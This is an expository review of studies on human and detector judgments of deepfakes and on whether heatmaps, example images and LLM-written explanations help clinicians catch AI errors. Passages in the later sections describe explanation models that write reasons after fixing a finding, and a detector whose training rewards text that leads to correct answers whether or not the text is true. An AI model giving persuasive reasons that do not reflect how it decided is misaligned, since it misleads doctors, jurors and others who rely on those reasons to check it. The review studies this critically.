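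People also have an advantage when they know the person on screen. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 young adults in Singapore short clips of public figures. The participants correctly judged whether a clip was real or fake 76% of the time, and in most trials they said they had combined what they saw and heard with what they already knew. Those who looked for oddities in the face identified 84% of the fakes, while those who relied on production quality identified only 48%. A detector that analyses pixels doesn't assess whether a politician would be likely to say the words in a clip. Jurors watching a stranger can't judge this from prior knowledge either, so results for public figures probably overstate how well people would do in cases that reach court.

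### Synthetic voices

Listeners have become worse at recognising genuine speech. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on recordings that included fakes from 138 speech-synthesis and voice-conversion systems. Listeners recognised 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the genuine recordings. In a 2021 test with 472 listeners and 13 older systems, the figures were 72.9% and 72.7%.

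Choong interprets the change as growing suspicion of recorded speech. But suspicion alone would have led listeners to catch more fakes, and they caught slightly fewer, so the newer voices were probably also harder to tell from real ones.

People did even worse on a different task in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), which asked 47 listeners to mark the parts of a recording that sounded synthetic. When the whole recording was synthetic, they detected it at a rate below chance, possibly because it contained no real speech for comparison. Yet their ratings of qualities such as expressiveness and clarity differed between real and synthetic speech, so they seem to have heard a difference without recognising it as a sign of forgery.

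These studies do not settle whether detectors judge voices better than people do. Choong notes that detectors are highly accurate on familiar synthesis systems but often fail on new ones, as video detectors do. Someone with a disputed recording usually doesn't know which system might have produced it, so they can't tell whether a detector is likely to be accurate on it.

### When people see the detector's score

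A detector that is more accurate than people may still not help them, because they may ignore its correct estimates and follow its wrong ones. Groh and colleagues tested this with deepfake videos. According to *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), 5,524 people without special expertise first judged a video, then saw the detector's estimate of the probability that it was fake, and then gave a final judgement. Correct estimates improved people's judgements, and wrong estimates often made them worse. On average, people's judgements improved because the detector was right more often than wrong.

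A newer experiment with a similar aim studied lies rather than deepfakes. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people had help from either a strong or a weak AI model in judging whether others were lying. The strong model had an AUC of 0.90 on its own, and people who saw its predictions reached 0.76. The weak model had an AUC of 0.54, close to guessing, and people who saw its predictions reached 0.57.

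People with the strong model would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. As the title states, they under-relied on it, wrongly rejecting some of its high-confidence classifications of people as lying. They may have been right to hesitate before calling someone a liar based on a model's output, but hesitating made them less accurate. People with the weak model ended up about as inaccurate as the model. The results may not fully apply to deepfakes, where viewers can sometimes find a visible flaw that confirms the score.

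A video detector's confidence score is a poor indicator of when the detector is wrong. Postiglione and colleagues put the confidence of people and detectors on a scale from 0.5 to 1. On the home videos, people averaged 0.90 when they were right and 0.77 when they were wrong, while detectors averaged 0.82 when right and 0.80 when wrong. A viewer who trusted only the detectors' most confident answers would have had little protection from their errors.

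*Beyond AI advice* argues against using the detector's score as advice. A person judges the video without seeing the score, and a formula then combines their answer with the detector's. The detector's mistakes therefore cannot lead the person to make the same ones, but the person also cannot use the score to look again at something they missed.

### Combining people and detectors

Postiglione and colleagues tested this kind of combination on their two sets of videos. The participants never saw a detector's score. The team first averaged the people's answers for each video, then averaged the detectors' scores, and gave the two averages equal weight:

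*combined score = ½ × (people's score + detectors' score)*

Suppose people give a fake video a score of 0.4, leaning slightly towards "real", and the detectors give it 0.9. The average is 0.65, which is above 0.5 and so correctly indicates a fake. Averaging corrects a mistake whenever the correct group's score is further from 0.5 than the other group's, so it works best when the two groups make mistakes on different videos.

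| Accuracy | DF40 | CharadesDF home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

On DF40, the mixed group of people and detectors did better than either people or detectors alone. On the home videos, it did no better than people alone, because even 95 detectors combined added little to people's judgments.

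Most of the improvement over a single person came from adding more people. Each of the 100 participants watched 60 of the 1,000 videos, so about six people judged each video. On DF40, going from one person to six raised accuracy by almost 15 points, and adding the detectors raised it by another five. The table therefore gives little information about how well one person would do with one detector, which is the more common situation outside a laboratory.

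The team also gave more weight to people and detectors that had done well on the other test videos. Working out these weights in a real dispute would require a set of similar videos with known answers. But plain averages did nearly as well, at 92.5% on DF40 and 91.4% on the home videos.

Postiglione and colleagues emphasise that combining people and detectors eliminated confident errors, meaning scores more than 0.7 away from the truth. Averaging partly explains this, since mixing in an uncertain score pulls a confident one towards the middle whether it is right or wrong. They also report that the people's combined scores and the detectors' combined scores were never confidently wrong on the same video. But on the home videos the people's scores had only eight such errors and the detectors' seven, out of 779 videos, so even unrelated errors would almost never have coincided.

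The kinds of error are better evidence that people and detectors complement each other. On the home videos, all eight of the people's confident errors were fakes they took for real, while all seven of the detectors' were real videos they scored as fake. The Florida results lean the same way, although the Northwestern counts are small.

Combining the judgments of a person and a detector helps less when one of them has little information. If their errors are unrelated, averaging their judgments equally gives a lower mean squared error than using the better one alone only if the worse one's mean squared error is less than three times as large. If their errors tend to coincide, that limit is lower. This may be the case for voices, as *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people and detectors tended to fail on the same types of fake.

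For the still faces in the Florida study, people could add almost nothing to the detector's judgment. If someone who could not tell the faces apart overruled the detector, which was 97% accurate, at random in a fifth of cases, accuracy would fall to about 78%. They would do best to accept every score, but then they would not be checking the detector. They could justify accepting every score only with outside evidence that the detector works on faces of this kind.

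In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people, including 17 deaf participants without cochlear implants, to judge whether clips of people talking were real or fake. When only the voice was fake, hearing participants recognised 90.3% of the fakes and the deaf group 41.2%. The deaf group called real clips fake about as often, so their answers did not distinguish fake voices from real ones. When the picture was fake too, which gave the deaf participants evidence they could see, all the groups scored between 84% and 87%.

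The hearing group's 90.3% is also much higher than the 71.2% in Choong's study. Pasternak's participants could see the speaker's face and compare the lips with the voice, and they heard fakes from far fewer systems. How useful a person is as a second judge depends on the particular fake as much as on the person.

### Practice and corrective feedback

Training could help people recognize deepfakes themselves, but the gains so far are modest. Hashmi and colleagues had 110 people judge 40 FakeAVCeleb videos and told them after each answer whether the video was real or fake. The participants then judged the same videos again in a new order, and their average accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. The same procedure with 40 DFDC videos raised accuracy from 59.5% to 68.2%.

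These gains are small, given that participants had already learned the right answer for every video. Someone who remembered every answer would have scored 100% the second time without learning anything about deepfakes. The study had no group that saw the videos twice without feedback, so its results don't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of repetition. It also doesn't show whether participants would have done better on new videos.

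Participants reversed 27.6% of their FakeAVCeleb judgements. Because there were only two possible answers, the overall gain in accuracy implies that about 16% of all judgements changed from wrong to right and 11% from right to wrong. Nearly one in five initially correct answers became wrong. Accuracy improved because participants missed fewer fakes, while they called real videos fake about as often as before. They remained overconfident, rating their accuracy about 12 points too high.

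In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), people practised on ten images with feedback, which the paper suggests were too few to help. It cites an earlier experiment in which feedback on 128 images improved people's judgement of generated faces but left their accuracy at chance. Teaching people how AI generates images did not help them spot fakes either. Another study that the paper cites found that watching real faces change step by step into synthetic ones did help, perhaps because it showed people what to look for.

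*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) is more optimistic. Its training combined a video about visual flaws in fake faces with practice tasks, and the researchers retested participants five months later on old and new images. In the main study, 89.9% of participants said the training had improved their ability, and several cues were still familiar to them after five months. The researchers interpret these responses as a sign that the effect lasts. But people are poor judges of their own skill at this task. In the Northwestern study, neither confidence beforehand nor familiarity with deepfakes predicted who would do well. Remembering a cue also helps little when a newer generator no longer produces that flaw.

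## Whether heatmaps and example images help people catch AI errors

Training people to find a signal themselves has brought only small gains, so many developers instead try to show people the basis for each detection. In medical imaging, they usually use a heatmap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of an AI system's output. Of these, 37 included heatmaps or similar displays, and 11 included example-based explanations, which show other images for comparison.

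A doctor could use a heatmap to catch an error if, for example, the software reports pneumonia but the heatmap highlights the patient's shoulder. This works only if the heatmap reflects what the model used, and if the doctor notices the problem and changes her mind. Even an accurate heatmap may not help anyone, and people may be persuaded by one that misrepresents the model's calculation.

### How software computes a heatmap

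The most common method in the review was Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which 20 of the studies used. It works with convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect patterns. The last of these filtering layers produces a set of *feature maps*, coarse grids that record how strongly each learned pattern is present in each part of the image. To explain a pneumonia score, the software does the following:

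1. It runs the X-ray through the network and stores the feature maps and the score.
2. It calculates how much the score would change if each value in each feature map rose slightly. This rate of change is the *gradient*.
3. It averages the gradients within each feature map, which gives the map a single weight. A positive weight means that the pattern raises the pneumonia score.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces any negative total with zero.
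5. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

Steps 3 and 4 are, in symbols:

*wₖ = (1/N) × Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i)*

*H(i) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i))*

Here *y* is the score, *Aₖ(i)* is the value of feature map *k* at grid position *i*, *N* is the number of grid positions, *wₖ* is the weight of map *k*, and *H(i)* is the heat at position *i*.

Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their values are 4 and 3, the heat is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. Where their values are 1 and 5, the total is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, which is set to zero. The second position gets no colour even though the pattern there lowered the score, so a blank area may still have affected the model's output.

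The grid is also coarse. A typical network reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A speck of calcium on a mammogram can be far smaller than one cell. The enlarged version blends smoothly from one colour to the next, which makes it look more precise than it is. Software also often rescales the colours for each image so that the highest value is always red, so a weak detection can look as red as a strong one.

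Other methods don't use gradients. Occlusion, for example, covers one part of the image at a time and records how the score changes. This is easier to understand but requires running the model many times.

### How example images work

An example-based explanation gives the viewer another image to compare with the patient's. One version shows similar training images with their known diagnoses. To find them, the network converts every image into a list of numbers, and the software selects the training images whose lists are closest to the patient's.

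A *prototype* network such as ProtoPNet compares parts of the new image with typical parts it learned in training, and calculates its output from how well they match. A *counterfactual* is a copy of the patient's image that software has changed as little as possible to get a different answer from the model. The viewer looks for the difference between the two images. If lightening one shadow in the lung changes the answer from "pneumonia" to "normal", the shadow influenced the model's original answer.

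With ProtoPNet, the comparison is part of the calculation that produces the output. Retrieved cases are less directly connected to that calculation. Two X-rays can have similar lists of numbers because the patients have the same disease, but also because they have the same build or were scanned on the same machine. A doctor who sees two similar X-rays side by side will probably assume that the resemblance she notices is the reason the system matched them.

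### Whether the explanation reflects the model

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what the model used. They can test a heatmap by covering the hottest area and running the model again. If the heatmap is faithful, the model's score should fall by more than it does when they cover a random area of the same size.

This test has two weaknesses. The score may fall only because an X-ray with a black patch looks unlike anything in the training data. Even if the heatmap is faithful, the score may also barely change when the same evidence is spread across the image, as seems to be the case with the signal for race in chest X-rays.

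*Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a systematic review, warns that heatmaps can be unstable, can change with how the image was prepared, and may mark areas that merely correlate with a diagnosis. Only the instability suggests that a heatmap is a poor guide to what the model used. For example, a small change in contrast could move the colour to another part of the lung without changing the model's score. If a model relies on something that merely correlates with disease, a faithful heatmap should mark it.

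Clinicians cannot tell by looking at a heatmap whether it faithfully shows what the model used. In one experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe, ten radiologists gave heatmaps of prostate scans low marks for trust and usefulness, mainly because the highlighted areas missed the lesions. The heatmaps may have misrepresented what the model used, or they may have shown correctly that it used something other than the lesion. A radiologist has good reason to distrust the model's output in either case, but the heatmap is faithful only in the second.

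### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The best way to test whether explanations help people catch errors is to give them wrong advice on purpose. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge why patients had acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have more than one. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

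The clinicians judged two cases without AI, then six with it. The predictions came from an ordinary model in three of those six cases and from a model the team had deliberately biased in the other three. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
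| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with heatmaps than without them (2.2 using the table's rounded figures). The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps could have slightly reduced accuracy or moderately improved it. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

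The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which should have made the bias easy to catch. But some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heatmap highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine.

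In this case the heatmap showed the fault, but the clinicians who saw it did not act on it. They may not have known what the colours meant, or they may have noticed that the colours were in an odd place and assumed the software had a reason. The experiment does not separate these explanations, which matters because training might fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. They recruited 220 US physicians, most of them still in training. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system, which was right for six and wrong for two. Half the study used local explanations, which were boxes around the areas behind the diagnosis. The other half used what the team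 called global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease with a note that the software had found the patient's image similar to it.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on the advice when the AI was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
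| Time spent on the advice when the AI was wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Neither explanation protected the physicians from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, about three quarters of their diagnoses were also wrong, and the small difference between boxes and examples could easily be chance. The study had no group without AI and no group with AI but no explanation, so the results cannot show how many physicians would have made the same mistakes alone, or whether either explanation was better than none.

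The boxes did help people accept correct advice. They helped most with a hiatus hernia, where accuracy was 97% with boxes and 80% with examples, and a rib fracture, where it was 64% with boxes and 46% with examples. Both groups scored 97% on a collapsed right lung. A reader can overlook a broken rib and then see it when someone points to it, which would explain why a box helped more than a picture of another patient's fracture.

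Physicians with boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. Prinster's team interprets this as "reliance without verification". There was no sign that they agreed less often when the advice was wrong, as they should have if they were checking properly. This is evidence against the other possible explanation, that the boxes could have sped up checking by showing physicians where to look. The physicians rated the two kinds of explanation as about equally useful, so their ratings would not have revealed the difference in their behaviour.

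The team's radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples by hand, so the experiment tested how people respond to explanations in these formats. It did not test whether such explanations accurately reflect how a model reached its answer. A heatmap from a working model would often be vaguer than a radiologist's box, and sometimes in the wrong place.

### Newer studies of breast and skin images

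Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested whether more explanation is better. Their 28 participants were 17 radiologists, five oncologists and six others who work with breast cancer. They classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with four versions of an AI system, ten images at a time:

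- With only the AI's diagnosis, they were right about 74% of the time.
- Adding a probability for each diagnosis changed almost nothing.
- Adding the suspected location of the tumour lowered accuracy to about 66%.
- Dividing the location into areas of high and low confidence gave about 67%.

Clinicians did better with all four versions than with no AI. The drop of seven points after the location appeared was statistically significant, but the location may not have caused it. Everyone used the four versions in the same order, so tiredness could have lowered the later scores. Each version had only ten images, so the drop was less than one image per clinician, and a few harder images or a few more AI errors in the later sets could also have caused it.

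The location also came from a separate network that outlines suspected tumours, not from a gradient calculation. It showed clinicians where the suspected tumour was but not why the software had classified it as malignant, which was the harder part of the task.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a companion paper on the same clinicians, reports that stress rose when the location first appeared. It also argues that confidence scores of 90% or more led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. That claim is doubtful because, in the results table, a 1.5-point drop for high confidence is marked as significant and an 8.7-point drop for low confidence as far from significant, so the two p-values may have been swapped. If so, the significant result is that clinicians did worse when the AI was unsure, as one would expect if the AI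 was wrong more often on those images.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to judge whether 16 magnified images showed melanomas or harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw only the AI's diagnosis, and in a second phase also saw which parts of the image supported it and a written description of the features there. With the explanations, their average accuracy, giving equal weight to melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

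The improvement is less than half an image per dermatologist, and 20 of the 76 did worse with the explanations. More importantly, the second phase used the same images as the first, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. No group looked twice without explanations. These explanations also differed from ordinary heatmaps because dermatologists had annotated the training images with the features they use. That makes the explanations easier to check, but limits them to features that dermatologists already know how to see.

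### What the wider research measured

Ud Din and colleagues could not combine their 51 studies in a meta-analysis because the tasks, explanations and outcomes differed too much. The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias.

Of the 34 studies in the review that directly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported an improvement with explanations. But some of these compared an explained AI system with no AI at all, so the improvement may have come from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The review counts this as an improvement, although adding the heatmap raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.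 When the heatmap led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were mistakes.

Only six of the 51 studies set out to test whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that explanations helped, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions in cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. The other was the ultrasound study by Rezaeian and colleagues, which the review rates as having a low risk of bias even though the conditions were in a fixed order.

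Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment, covering 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, which they left out of their main analysis because it used hand-designed explanations. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced over-reliance. This fits the result from Jabbour's team, and together the two experiments are much better evidence than the many small surveys in which clinicians say they find heatmaps clear.

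Much other research could not have detected over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans at the bedside or in the clinic. Fifteen did not mention explanations, and none of the 20 tested whether an explanation changed anyone's decision.

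Example images are more promising than heatmaps, according to the review, because they make people compare cases instead of looking at a coloured area. Both studies that reduced over-reliance used this kind of comparison. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against each diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

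These results are promising but limited, and the review's case for example images is weaker than it appears. In its largest study, 118 participants preferred counterfactual images to heatmaps and reported more trust in the system. But they were not medical experts, and greater trust does not help people notice errors. In another experiment, prototypes made six clinicians more confident in the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. Ud Din and colleagues discuss that result under heatmaps, although their table classifies prototype networks as example-based.

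How the examples are chosen probably matters more than whether the explanation is an image or a heatmap. In Prinster's experiment, the example always showed the disease the AI had suggested, so when the AI was wrong, the physician saw a textbook picture of the wrong disease and nothing that pointed to the right one. The ten clinicians who saw evidence on both sides had at least some basis for disagreeing with the AI.

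### The case for heatmaps

The strongest argument for heatmaps and boxes is that most AI advice is right. In Prinster's experiment, accuracy was 7.5 points higher with boxes than with examples when the AI was right, and 2.5 points lower when it was wrong. If those differences hold elsewhere, boxes lead to more correct diagnoses whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. In the experiment, where the AI was right three quarters of the time, overall accuracy was about 75% with boxes and 70% with examples. A hospital might reasonably choose boxes, as long as it does not rely on them to catch the AI's mistakes.

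Physicians also spent almost four seconds less on advice with boxes than on advice with examples, which adds up over a day of reading. But this comparison does not show that boxes are faster than no explanation, and the most detailed display in the ultrasound study slowed clinicians down.

Heatmaps can also expose a model that has learned the wrong thing. Technicians often place a letter on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. If one hospital has sicker patients and its own style of letter, a model can learn to predict disease from the letter. If the brightest spot on a heatmap were on the letter, even people without medical training could see the problem. Problems of this kind are common. *Mask of Truth* (2025) describes how imaging models come to rely on irrelevant parts of the picture, which makes them look more accurate in testing than they are on images from elsewhere.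 It adds that many methods for detecting such shortcuts work only if researchers already know what to look for. People can use a heatmap without knowing this in advance, although someone still has to recognise the marked object as irrelevant.

This work suits developers and hospital safety teams better than a doctor with a patient waiting. A developer can look through hundreds of heatmaps, notice that they keep highlighting the same corner of the film, and retrain the model. A doctor sees one heatmap at a time and may dismiss an odd one as a quirk. Someone looking for faults would probably have caught the biased model in Jabbour's experiment by reviewing a few dozen of its heatmaps.

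### When the marked area looks normal

All of these experiments used images in which the reader could see at least part of the evidence. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians without AI were right 73% of the time. Prinster's X-rays showed fractures, collapsed lungs and pneumonia, and ultrasound images of breast tumours and magnified pictures of moles also contain features that specialists can read. None of the experiments tested a signal that people cannot perceive, so their results don't directly apply to imperceptible detections.

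There is little reason to expect better results when people cannot see what the AI detected. A doctor can check a visible finding herself, but when the tissue in the coloured area looks normal, she can rely only on the model's output. An early tumour and a trace of how the machine processed the image could produce the same patch of colour.

A doctor can still reject a detection if the heatmap marks something absurd, but the remaining detections are only slightly more likely to be correct. In an invented example, software flags 100 mammograms, and 20 of the women have cancer. The heatmap falls outside the breast for one of the 20 correct flags and 16 of the 80 false ones. A doctor who dismisses those 17 removes a fifth of the false alarms but misses one cancer. Of the 83 flags left, 19 are correct, or 23%, compared with 20% before. The improvement will be similarly small whenever most wrong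 detections mark a believable place.

People also find it harder to recognise an absurd heatmap when they expect the software to see more than they do. If a heatmap for pneumonia highlights the bones, doctors know enough about the disease to say that this is a poor reason for the diagnosis. When software predicts race from a chest X-ray, nobody knows enough about the signal it uses to say which highlighted areas would be absurd. A juror who sees a heatmap of a supposedly fake video is in a similar position. If it highlights the jaw, she may start to see something odd there, whether or not anyone has altered the jaw.

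Example images have the same problem if people have to judge the resemblance by eye, since two normal-looking mammograms will resemble each other whatever the software found. But retrieved cases have known outcomes, which a heatmap doesn't provide. If eight of the ten past mammograms closest to a woman's own belonged to women who later developed cancer, her doctor has some reason for concern, even if the doctor can see nothing in any of the images. For this to work, the software would have to retrieve the nearest cases whatever their outcome, not only those that agree with its detection. The doctor would also need to know what share of the women in the searched collection developed cancer, because eight out of ten means little if most of them did.

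## Whether written explanations help or mislead

A written explanation can name a feature and give the reason it suggests a disease or a forgery, whereas a heatmap only colours an area, and the reader has to work out what matters there. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write such explanations for X-rays, skin photographs and suspected deepfakes, and their explanations are just as fluent when the detection is wrong.

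### How a language model writes a reason

Software divides the image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The language model receives these lists with a written instruction and produces text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely every possible next word is, given the image, the instruction and the text so far.

In many systems, the answer exists before the writing starts. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, used a system of this kind for chest X-rays. One part of the network chose a finding, such as pneumonia. Another part received the image features and that finding, and wrote a sentence to go with them. In symbols:

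*P(text | image, finding) = P(word₁ | image, finding) × P(word₂ | word₁, image, finding) × …*

Every term takes the finding as given, so the model writes the text that best fits the finding even if the finding is wrong. The text cannot have caused the finding, because the finding came first. The stated reason will be roughly right if the text and the finding depend on the same features of the image, but nothing in the design guarantees that they do.

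The model had learned to write from sentences in real radiology reports, so its explanations could contain only the kinds of reasons that radiologists give. This matters for imperceptible detections because, if a network found a tumour from a pattern that no radiologist had ever described, the text would still mention something familiar, such as a cloudy area or a blurred border.

According to Hopf, Wu and Timofte (2026), in *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection*, explainable deepfake detectors often work in the same order: the detector decides and a language model explains afterwards. Their own detector can write its reasons first. During training, it earned a reward for each attempt:

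*reward = format score + 0.01 × (1 − |label − p|)*

The format score is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 for a fake image and 0 for a real one, and *p* is the model's probability that the image is fake. Suppose the model says a fake image contains a strange shadow, then gives a probability of 0.9. The part in brackets is 0.9 whether or not the shadow is there. Training therefore favours text that leads to correct answers, whether or not that text is true.

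The detector also hardly needed written reasons to perform well. Its average AUC was 0.933 before it learned to write them and 0.935 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance, and it wrote no reasons in the test that gave the second figure. When it wrote a reason first, its final probability was almost always close to 0 or 100%. A reader would then see a persuasive paragraph and a near-certain score, without the warning that a middling score can give.

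### True observations and wrong conclusions

Kayser's team tested their system on 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. They saw only the advice for 20 images, the advice and a heatmap for 20, the advice and a written reason for 20, and all three for the remaining 20. Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the advice was right.

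A written explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still support the wrong disease. For example, cloudy areas in the lungs can come from pneumonia, bleeding or excess fluid. When the AI was wrong but the written explanation was comparatively correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. Across all the wrong advice, their accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with text than with heatmaps. A reader who checked every statement against the X-ray could still be misled if she did not also consider which other diseases fit the same facts.

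Text made people more willing to agree with the AI in general. They accepted 67.3% of its advice when it came with text and 63.8% when it did not. This helped them when the AI was right but the explanation was poor. Over all 80 images, accuracy was similar across the four displays.

The system was weak by current standards, with an AUC of 0.75. A better language model would describe images more accurately, but the problem would remain if it still used those descriptions to support a wrong answer.

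### Lay people and doctors judging skin disease

A larger experiment used GPT-4V, a more capable model from OpenAI, to explain the predictions of a separate image classifier. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, and the classifier was right on ten of them.

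Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The changes, in percentage points, depended on the display:

| | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written reason | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Because there were only two possible answers, every change in the table is a move towards the AI's answer. Written reasons moved people furthest in both directions. The similar images, like Prinster's textbook examples, always showed the diagnosis the software had predicted.

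MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* attributes the lay participants' improvement largely to deference to the AI. The figures support that, although participants would have done even better by copying every AI answer, which would have made them right 83% of the time. These figures imply that a written explanation helps more than a prediction alone when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. In breast screening, most women the software flags are healthy. If the people reading those scans responded as the lay participants did, adding an explanation to each flag would do more harm than good.

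GPT-4V's explanations seldom described features that were not there. In one case, the classifier had labeled an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. The mole did look somewhat irregular. A dermatologist would know that harmless moles can look like this, but a lay reader probably would not.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, in which they typed up to three diagnoses from a photograph of a skin disease, with no patient history. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points when they saw only the AI's prediction and by 17.7 points when they also saw a written reason, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives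 the same figures and the same caution for the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

Doctors may not have resisted the AI's errors as well as has been claimed. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, but they were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would get the same score. Medical students deferred to the AI more than doctors did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise protects people.

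The doctors also rejected a lot of good advice, which hurt their accuracy more than following bad advice did. The AI was right in about four cases in five, but doctors using it ranked the correct diagnosis first in only about a third of cases and included it among their three answers in about 60%.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Specialists gained more from written reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases each. Every case had a short patient history and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different form: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

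| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Only the 12.2-point gain clearly differed from the results without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2).

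The lists have the clearest problem. They didn't make the radiologists more critical, even though doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages readers from thinking of a sixth. This may be part of the explanation, but in three of the seven cases where the list's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second, and the radiologists still mostly chose the first.

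The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Radiologists who saw only a short answer rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the reasoning, although Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. The step-by-step group also had better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps changed some of its diagnoses. It was right on 16 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with short answers and 13 with lists.

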